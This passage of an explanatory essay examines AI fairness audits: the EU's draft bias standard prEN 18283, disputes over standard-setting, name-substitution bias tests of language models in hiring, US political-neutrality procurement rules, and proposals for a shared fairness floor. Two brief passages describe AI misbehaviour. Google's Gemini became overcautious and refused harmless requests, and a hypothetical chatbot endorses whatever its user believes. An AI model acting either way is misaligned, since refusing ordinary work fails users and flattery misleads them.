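From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the AI Act, so most will probably follow the standard. The presumption applies only to that Act, so an employer whose hiring tool met the standard could still lose a discrimination case, because judges would still decide such cases individually.

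The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. When the Commission assesses a standard, it uses a checklist that requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These requirements are reasonable for a standard on lift cables but much harder to meet in one on fairness. Davis and Schmidt warn that a standard on bias could easily be too vague to help anyone, or too prescriptive to suit the variety of AI systems and of people's values.

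### What the international documents offered

CEN and CENELEC had earlier work to build on. Smith (2023) notes in *Operationalising AI bias standards* that the 2021 ISO/IEC report, which left fairness undefined, defines 23 types of bias. The report also describes ways to assess and treat them. A later ISO/IEC specification (2024) focuses on treatment, including how to identify the people affected, set acceptance criteria, test a model and adjust its data or training. IEEE, an international engineers' association, has its own standard, IEEE 7003. According to the AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of such documents, it describes methods to help developers certify how they worked to eliminate negative bias. Such a certificate describes the developer's work, so an outsider cannot tell from it how large a disparity remains.

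CEN and CENELEC adopted both ISO/IEC documents, but neither document is a full standard. Davis and Schmidt find that neither the later specification nor a separate CEN-CENELEC document on data governance addresses the contested question of what bias is and how to correct it properly. They suggest that the question should be easier for Europeans than for a worldwide body, because Europeans can start from the EU's catalogue of fundamental rights.

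The Commission has also been wary of adopting international standards. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because risk means something different in the standard than in the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity under the Act.

### The draft standard on bias

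JTC 21's own answer is prEN 18283, a draft European standard. Work on it began in November 2024, and the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what the standard would require of a provider, the company that develops a system.

| Step | What the provider must do | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
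| 1. Groups | Identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Women, older applicants |
| 2. Metric | Choose a metric for each risk and justify it | True positive rate |
| 3. Tolerance | Fix the acceptable error before testing | A gap of at most five percentage points |
| 4. Tests | Test the data and the system's output | Compare the rates for men and women |
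| 5. Record | Put these choices in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation | A file that authorities can inspect |

Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground and lists many examples, including sex, race, social origin, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. New York's auditors have to consider only sex and race or ethnicity. The longer list is an improvement, but compliance with it is hard to test. Few employers know which applicants are gay or belong to a religious minority, and EU privacy law restricts the collection of this information. A package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 eases the restriction somewhat by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers still have to persuade people to supply the data.

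Tests of the data and of the system's output are mandatory, but tests of what then happens to people are only recommended. Records from Barcelona's employment agency show that in real estate and architecture, women's share of candidates fell by almost half between the matching stage and the shortlists, which human analysts drew up. A provider who tested only the matching software's output would have missed that drop.

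The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must show that its system is acceptable. Huang and Hooker placed the same burden on car insurers. This makes small samples a problem for the provider. The hiring program with 100 applicants from each group selected exactly 80% of the qualified people in both. But only 50 people in one group and 30 in the other were qualified, so the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +15 percentage points. The program would not pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of five points. Even if the two rates stayed identical, the provider would need about 925 applicants from each group to pass.

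### What the provider still decides

Suppose four companies sell that same hiring program, and each has tested it on 10,000 applicants per group, so chance hardly affects the results. Each has followed the draft's steps but made its own choices.

| Provider | Metric | Tolerance fixed in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | True positive rate | Gap of at most 5 points | 80% and 80% | Pass |
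| Second | Selection rate | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.76 | Fail |
| Third | Selection rate | Impact ratio of at least 0.7 | 0.76 | Pass |
| Fourth | Positive predictive value | Gap of at most 10 points | 80% and 63% | Fail |

Auditors who all used the first company's bias profile would agree with each other. New York has not achieved that consistency. But the verdict on identical software could be reversed if another auditor used a different company's profile. According to the draft, providers cannot optimise every metric at once, and each provider may choose among them.

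There are good reasons for this. A metric that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a program that detects cancer, and neither the public nor the courts have settled on one. The duty to justify each choice should also restrain companies somewhat, since the third company would have to explain to an authority why it accepts a ratio of 0.7. A provider that sets the tolerance before testing cannot adjust it after seeing a bad result. This safeguard is weaker when a company has sold a similar program for years, because it already knows roughly what its impact ratio will be and can set a tolerance that it expects to meet.

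The draft resembles the procedure of Jafta and colleagues, who also wanted to standardise steps instead of a number and to calibrate the threshold to each population. However, the draft lets the company decide what a fair system would look like, while they gave that decision to the regulator. According to BSI, the committee's companion draft on risk management similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels.

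The wording of the scope also favours providers. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German project page for the draft, says that the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" (the deployer is the organisation that uses the system). A provider whose program rewards years of continuous service, and so disadvantages many women, might argue that it wanted this preference and that the standard doesn't apply. An authority could reject this argument because the scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, but clearer wording would prevent the argument.

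This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission will have to decide whether a choice is still arbitrary once the provider has written down a reason for it. It probably can't insist on a particular metric, because it says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard matches the law.

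### Who checks, and who can see

Most providers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare will assess their own compliance. Napolitano notes that the Act does not require an external audit of most of these systems before organisations start using them. A provider can also declare that its system isn't high-risk, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's law covers them.

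An assessment by the provider could still count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition, as long as the assessors are separate from the engineers. But the same company would then choose the metric, set the tolerance, run the test and announce the verdict. Public authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards, and how often they do will largely determine how carefully providers write their justifications.

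The AI Act and EU privacy law give the people a system judges certain rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but no right to learn in advance which fairness metric the provider chose and why, what biases it found or how much disparity it accepts. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Each system in Europe will have a pass mark that applicants can't see. New York's law sets no pass mark, but applicants there can read an employer's impact ratios if the employer publishes them.

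Napolitano gives the example of Facebook's job advertisements. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed the advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the ones for mechanics 6% of the time. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that this way of delivering advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision, arguing that the algorithm simply looks for the people most interested in what an advertisement offers.

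A provider that shared Meta's view could try to write it into a bias profile. It might choose to compare how often men and women click on the advertisements they see, and it could pass easily because that metric ignores who is shown each advertisement. An authority might reject the justification, but outsiders would not know there was anything to dispute. The Facebook case came to light only because outsiders investigated.

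Publishing the metric, the tolerance and the reasons for them would place little burden on a provider and would let others challenge the choice. It would also carry little of the risk of publishing every bias profile in full, which might expose trade secrets or help applicants game a system.

### The dispute over the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards and that the Commission was letting this happen out of public view. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

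The legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in public access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting should be open too. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

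CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. Their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what without consent, except for what appears in official minutes. The Commission's staff can see which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

The evidence on industry's dominance is less clear. The Commission cites a spring 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and warns that the respondents may not be representative. If a bare majority of respondents (74) belonged to those groups, and none of the 49 non-respondents did, the true share would be 38%. The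 figure also depends on who counts as independent, which is why the complaint included a request that consultants name their clients.

The national committees behind JTC 21 vary too. BSI (2023) counted 118 experts on its AI committee, and no single category, such as large companies, small companies or academics, made up more than 24%. But headcounts are a weak measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may manage only a few.

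Defenders of the process make three main points. The first is that turning a legal duty into a test engineers can run takes expertise, and companies employ many of the people who have it. In ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Commission officials blame the delays in the committee's work largely on a shortage of technical experts. The Commission adds that if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups, companies that make AI systems could not take part at all. That is a good argument against excluding these companies, but it doesn't justify withholding their names.

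Defenders also point to the range of groups that take part. The trade union confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, and an association of small businesses runs the group responsible for risk and quality management. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, is also an active participant. The EU funds some of this participation through grants for standards work of all kinds, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. They also have no vote. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an account of another draft, describes a process in which countries vote and the 17 partner and liaison organisations can only comment.

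A draft standard can fail at the public enquiry. The committee's draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote in early 2026 because too few countries supported it and those countries represented too little of the population. The drafters had to go back through all the comments.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, having found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The Commission had already proposed a new law on standardisation that autumn, with new requirements on transparency and inclusivity (Adach, *Revision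 of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The EU's legislators have yet to adopt it.

Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma for standards bodies. A standards body can answer the moral questions itself, which it arguably has no authority to do, or it can look for a consensus among people whose interests conflict, which may not exist. Keeping better minutes would not resolve this. The committee's draft on bias avoids the dilemma by leaving the metric and the tolerance to providers, who have even less public authority than the committee. The committee did make some value choices, notably to place the burden of proof on providers and to make tests of real-world outcomes optional. Open meetings would let people contest those choices but would not reveal the tolerances, because each company will set them later in its own documentation.

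### Whether the standard will be ready

The July 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the obligations for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, and that the delay gives the committee time to publish its standards.

CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the standards available by the end of 2026. To speed up the work, they asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well. The *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But when the final vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are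 left for the next version of the standard. If this happens with the bias draft, an equality body that objects this winter to the optional outcome tests could at best hope to change the second edition, and it might achieve more if the draft failed the enquiry.

In December 2026 prEN 18283, the standard on bias, is still a draft, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. If its enquiry lasts 12 weeks, as the enquiry on the quality management standard did, it will close by late January 2027. The quality management standard became the first to support the AI Act when the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, just under a year after its enquiry opened. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited around October 2027, and providers would have about two months to choose their metrics, set their tolerances and run the tests.

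## Auditing chatbots and AI agents

The draft standard on bias assumes that a provider knows what its system decides. But a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has many uses. The same model may rank CVs for a recruiter and write a wedding speech for someone else. Developers also use these models to build agents, systems that act for a user, for instance by rejecting an applicant or moving a patient up a queue.

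Metrics for yes-or-no decisions fit chatbots and AI agents badly. A true positive rate requires a correct answer for each case, but a request for a wedding speech has no single correct answer. A selection rate requires a pool of applicants, but a chatbot's developer doesn't know whose CVs a recruiter will paste in. Users also live under different laws and social norms, so a criterion that suits a recruiter in Ohio may not suit one in Osaka. Auditors have mostly responded by making up their own test cases.

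### Changing only the name

The usual method adapts the audit studies that social scientists run on employers. In one published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, randomly assigning each a name common among white or Black Americans. The CVs with white names got about 50% more replies. To test a language model, an auditor writes one CV, puts different names on it, submits each version in a separate prompt and compares the answers. If the versions with one group's names consistently do worse, the names must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

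This test assumes that a name, and the group it suggests, should make no difference, which is the norm behind the ban on disparate treatment. The design also avoids the conflict between metrics, because every group has the same invented applicants and therefore the same base rate. A model that ignored the names would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity at once. But the same model could still have an impact ratio of 0.76 with a recruiter's real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups.

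Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AgentFairBench* to test models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote profiles of 24 job candidates, 12 borrowers and 12 patients, and varied the name on each profile to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model had to make a decision about each version and give it a score, from 0 to 100 for job candidates. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision. Others told the model to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the requests because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

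That variation nearly led them to a false conclusion. In an early draft, they took the gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores and compared it with the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial disparity. But six numbers spread out more than two do even when they all come from the same source. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1. For random variation that follows a bell curve, the ratio is

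(average range of six scores)/(average difference between two scores) = 2.534/1.128 ≈ 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent disparity was therefore an artefact, and an auditor who made the same mistake could fail a model that ignored names completely.

With the comparison corrected, most gaps were no larger than chance would produce. Morla and colleagues then looked for small, recurring differences. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced differences between group averages as large as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a statistically significant pattern, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group's.

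The count of four depends on how one corrects for running many tests. A stricter correction leaves three. The rule that Morla and colleagues first wrote down gives six, but they changed it when they saw that it counted some data twice. Black men's names came last in the comparison with the study's largest gap, 4.5 points, which narrowly missed significance.

Only one combination fell below the four-fifths threshold. The model advanced Black women's names in 64.6% of decisions and white men's in 50%, a ratio of 0.77. With 48 decisions for each group, the z-test that Bommasani and colleagues used on pymetrics gives a value of about 1.4, well below the usual significance cutoff of 1.96. An auditor who required both a low ratio and a significant difference would therefore have passed the model. However, the z-test ignores the matching of the profiles, and the shuffling test did find a pattern.

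A name also suggests more than race and sex. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names, the models rated the Hispanic ones as belonging to people born abroad 70% and 100% of the time, so a low score for those names might reflect a bias against immigrants. The test also provides less evidence about agents than its title suggests, because each decision was a single reply and the model never carried anything out. Morla and colleagues offer it as a screen for developers to run before release, and a full run on one of the cheaper models costs about $2.20. They warn against citing a pass as proof of legal compliance.

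### Stereotypes in open-ended text

Many chatbot answers contain no decision for an auditor to compare. For a reference letter, the auditor can still change the name, generate many letters and count the words that describe achievement or warmth. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Wan and colleagues found warmer and less achievement-oriented language in letters for women than in letters for men. Older tests, such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one without the stereotype.

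These tests assume that a model shouldn't describe people by the stereotypes of their group, even if nobody loses a job as a result. The norm is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which descriptions are stereotypes and which are harmful. Being called warm might help a nurse but not an engineer. Members of the public disagreed about similar cases in the crowd-audited atlas. The tests also have no obvious tolerance for differences between groups, because nobody has established how many more mentions of kindness make a letter unfair.

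Finding no bias in a model's text is weak evidence that its decisions are fair. Morla and colleagues argue that a model could answer questions about groups even-handedly and still treat applicants from those groups differently when it has to choose between them. Their results don't demonstrate this, but the possibility is a good reason to test decisions directly when a model makes them.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

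All these tests count a difference between groups as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that some differences are correct. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a chatbot that gives the same answer about it for both is wrong. They also suggest that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype about Muslims.

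They built a test of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. It includes questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and questions where it doesn't, so a model can't do well by always treating groups alike or by always telling them apart. Wang and colleagues separate three kinds of test question:

- Descriptive questions depend on facts, such as who is subject to the draft.
- Normative questions depend on values, such as which insult does more harm.
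- Correlation questions measure whether a model associates a group with some trait, without settling whether the association is true or acceptable.

An auditor can check a descriptive answer against a statute, although the answer key would have to change if Congress extended the draft to women. A normative answer has no similar source to check it against, and the key records somebody's moral judgement.

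Based on results from ten models, Wang and colleagues treat difference awareness as a separate dimension of fairness, and they suggest that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken it. This would be expected if those methods teach a model to ignore groups altogether. A developer who trains a model to pass name-substitution tests could therefore make it fail a test of difference awareness.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes a more hopeful explanation for the poor scores, which is that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to spot the difference and decide what follows from it at once. Asking first whether a relevant difference exists and then what to decide improved results significantly across four benchmarks and ten models. The same model may therefore pass or fail an audit depending on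 how the auditor words the prompt. Most users won't ask in two stages, so the one-stage score is probably closer to what they experience.

The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for images of German soldiers from 1943 and received some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

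The norm Google had in mind makes sense for a prompt such as "a doctor", which has no single correct picture. Users could fairly complain if every doctor were a white man. An auditor who tested only prompts like that would have seen varied images and passed the system, but one who asked for historical scenes would have failed it. The result of auditing a system like this therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts, much as the result of auditing a hiring program depends on the choice of metric.

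### Which way hiring tests now point

Most hiring audits were designed to detect discrimination against women and minorities, but some newer AI models favour these groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 paired job postings each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured applicants with white names by 2.1 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and its 2026 model showed no significant gap. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 favoured men over women by 1.9 points, while the newer models favoured women or treated both sexes alike.

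Other studies also found that models favor women in hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. One older model was up to three times as likely to hire women when the prompt included an instruction meant to reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting, and all of them gave women's names higher scores on average. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, at 0.38 standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, and was not statistically significant for Llama 3.3.

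The evidence on race is less consistent. A 2025 study by An and colleagues used about 361,000 randomised CVs and found that leading models scored Black men lower but Black women higher. An auditor who compared only Black and white applicants would have averaged the two effects. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested models that retrieve CVs by their similarity to a job description, and the models favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. Morla and colleagues cite a study by Haim and colleagues in which a chatbot gave the least advantageous advice for Black women's names. A model might therefore favour Black women when it scores their CVs but disadvantage them when they ask it for advice.

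*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that models advantaged female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, so models do not favour disadvantaged groups in general. It links these patterns to alignment training, in which developers teach a model how they want it to behave. If this is right, developers trying to remove one bias may have introduced another.

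Auditors who accept these numbers still disagree about how to interpret them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* takes the strict view that favouring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. US employment law is close to this view. Title VII also protects white people and men, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that had made it harder for members of majority groups to sue.

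On another view, when two applicants have identical CVs, the CV of the one who had to overcome more to earn it may be better evidence of ability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* notes that human employers sometimes reason this way. Somebody who thinks hiring should make up for past exclusion might also welcome a small preference for women, as the ISO/IEC report does. An auditor can't settle this disagreement by running more prompts, because the two sides expect the same results but judge them differently.

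Fairness norms also differ on how large a gap must be to count as a violation. If a model selects 53% of Black applicants and 50% of equally qualified white ones, the impact ratio is 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule. But that rule was made for disparate impact, and the law on disparate treatment has no such tolerance. An employer breaks it by rejecting even one person because of race, so a three-point gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be a violation.

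It is also unclear how far these results apply to real recruitment. Morla and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias removed hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. A recruiter's prompt that describes the company's culture and requirements could produce a gap that none of these studies measured. I expect the newer models to favour women slightly more often than men, but the particular tool would still need to be tested.

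### Political neutrality as a rival norm

The tests so far protect groups of people, but since 2025 the US government has also required the language models it buys to be neutral between political views. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to buy only models that are truthful and that are neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, as Gemini had done.

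The two kinds of fairness can conflict. The order counts unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI, but New York's hiring auditors must report results for combinations of race and sex, an intersectional measure. And if a user asks why Black applicants get fewer replies from employers, a truthful chatbot would have to mention the experiments that found discrimination. Officials might disagree about whether that answer is factual or ideological.

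The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to turn the order into instructions. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model was built and tested. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo contains no metric or pass mark, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

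Agencies then wrote their own contract terms. The Department of Energy set out its terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote three versions. The first was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the second, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final wording.

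| Date | Terms | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GSA, first draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, with DEI named as a dogma |
| May 2026 | Department of Energy | Ensure that default answers favour no party, ideology or viewpoint, and check again every year |
| June 2026 | GSA, second draft | Ensure neutrality, with no allowance for effort and no mention of DEI |
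| October 2026 | GSA, final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |

Although the executive order did not change, a model could have met one version and breached another within a few months. The Energy Department's version is also hard to satisfy literally. A chatbot that says the Moon landings happened disadvantages the view that they were faked, yet the clause also requires factual answers.

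Contractors objected that they couldn't promise neutrality. Most of them build on or use models that other companies control, according to CGP (2026), an association of government suppliers. GSA's final clause, in force since 19 October, is milder but still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means. Under the June draft, the government could also have kept its tests secret unless it used the results against a contractor. A supplier in that position can't know the audit criterion in advance, whereas Verma and colleagues ask for a predefined standard.

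### How companies test for neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

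OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of it. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers scored above zero, so a pass mark of zero would be unreasonable, but the company didn't propose another.

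Anthropic tests for political bias by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and comparing the depth and quality of help in the two answers. Fortune (2025) noted that the company publicised this work while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic conceded that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it.

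The two tests can score the same behaviour differently, because Anthropic's rewards equal service to both sides while OpenAI's rewards restraint towards each. Suppose a chatbot enthusiastically endorses whatever its user believes, whether the user is conservative or liberal. It could score well for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, because its paired answers would be equally helpful. OpenAI's grader would mark both answers down for amplifying the user's view.

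Using the same test doesn't guarantee agreement either. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex, or when one side got a much more persuasive argument. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Both graders had the same instructions but weighted them differently, as two human auditors might.

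### A company's own rules as the criterion

OpenAI took the standard for its political test from its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Such a document has a date, sets an expectation before the audit starts, and helps an auditor distinguish a malfunction from a policy. If Google had published a rule in 2023 that Gemini should vary the people in its pictures except in historical scenes, anyone could have shown that its pictures of soldiers broke the rule.

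An audit against a company's own rules can't show that those rules are fair. OpenAI wrote the standard, the model answers and the grading instructions for its test, and built the grader. An outside auditor could repeat the test and find that OpenAI had reported it honestly, but would still be measuring agreement with OpenAI. Public participation has done little to change this so far, since Anthropic decided for itself what to adopt from Collective Constitutional AI. The verdict would also depend on whose rules the auditor used, as with Europe's bias profiles.

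The rules are becoming less specific too. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This may well produce better answers, but it makes auditing harder, because two people are more likely to agree on whether an answer broke a detailed rule than on whether it showed care. None of the five values defines how large a gap between groups of job applicants is acceptable.

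The executive order nevertheless gives such documents some official weight, because suppliers can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing their specifications, instructions or test results. A company that disclosed a political slant might therefore satisfy that requirement more easily than one with a smaller slant that it had never written down.

Published rules work best for checking whether a company keeps its promises. An employer who rejects applicants on a chatbot's advice is still subject to discrimination law.

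## Proposals for a standard that tolerates disagreement

Legislators, technical committees and companies have all written standards without settling what fairness is. Several researchers think auditors will always have to work without a settled definition, because reasonable people will keep disagreeing. Their proposals differ mainly in how much agreement they require.

### A floor that rival views share

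Rawls defended a single theory of justice in 1971, but he came to doubt that a free society would ever unite behind one. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he looked for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people with different religions and philosophies can each accept for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce like the one that sometimes held between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, who tolerated each other because neither could win and would have stopped once they were strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power. The four-fifths rule, at least as a federal guideline, was closer to a truce by that test, since the EEOC dropped it once its opponents had the votes.

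In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) applies a related idea to automated decisions. A bank that rejects a loan applicant owes her a justification, but the two may hold different standards. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the applicant's do, anyone can veto even a careful and accurate system. Binns proposes requiring the bank to justify its system by principles that all reasonable people could accept, and he expects those principles to emerge from reflection.

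An auditor would need something more definite, and could look for it by asking whether real systems are defensible under any serious view of fairness. Narayanan's essay describes some candidates. For example, journalists in Bavaria tested Retorio, a program that scores job applicants from video interviews, and got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

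| System | Does a rival view defend it? | Result under a shared floor |
|---|---|---|
| Retorio's scores, which rose with a bookshelf | No | Fail |
| Amazon's CV screener, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's" | No | Fail |
| A Dutch system that accused people of welfare fraud without a chance to appeal | No | Fail |
| COMPAS | Yes, on grounds of predictive parity | No finding |
| The hiring program with an impact ratio of 0.76 | Yes, on grounds of equal opportunity | No finding |

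The floor is therefore specific enough that real systems fail it, including some that affected thousands of people. It should also be fairly stable across places and over time, because a change of government is unlikely to make bookshelves an acceptable criterion. However, it doesn't settle the disputes that first made people want fairness audits.

*The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) raises the further objection that everyone can agree that similar people deserve similar treatment and still disagree about which people are similar. A minimum standard made of tests would have less of this problem than one made of maxims, which auditors would interpret according to their own views. For example, an auditor needs no theory of justice to add a bookshelf to a video and check whether the score changes.

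*Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay published through the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, suggests a stricter minimum. If a system's false positive rates differ between groups by more than 20%, it should need a written justification before deployment. COMPAS would need a justification under this rule, but the rule doesn't specify whether the 20% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points, which can change the result when both rates are low. People who believe in predictive parity would also reject the rule as a test of fairness, although they would only have to give their reasons to comply with it.

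### Open values and a fixed procedure

People who can't agree on a metric may still agree on how to choose one. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong observes that each metric suits somebody. A judge wants a high-risk label to be reliable, as measured by predictive value, while a minority defendant wants to be no more likely than anyone else to get that label by mistake. Because the choice of metric favours one of them, Wong considers it political and wants a procedure that the losing side could accept.

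He takes the procedure from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who devised it for health insurers deciding which treatments to cover. Under its four conditions, the decision-maker must publish the decision and its reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, hear appeals and revise the decision when better arguments appear, and answer to someone who enforces the other three.

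Under this approach, an audit criterion would have a version number, as software does. Each version would state the metric, the groups, the tolerance, who chose them and why, when it took effect and when it would next be reviewed. Suppose a regulator requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 in version 1 and raises it to 0.85 in version 2, which takes effect in 2029. A hiring tool that scores 0.82 in 2027 would pass under version 1, but if it scored 0.84 in 2029, it would fail under version 2.

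| | Version 1 (at least 0.80) | Version 2 (at least 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
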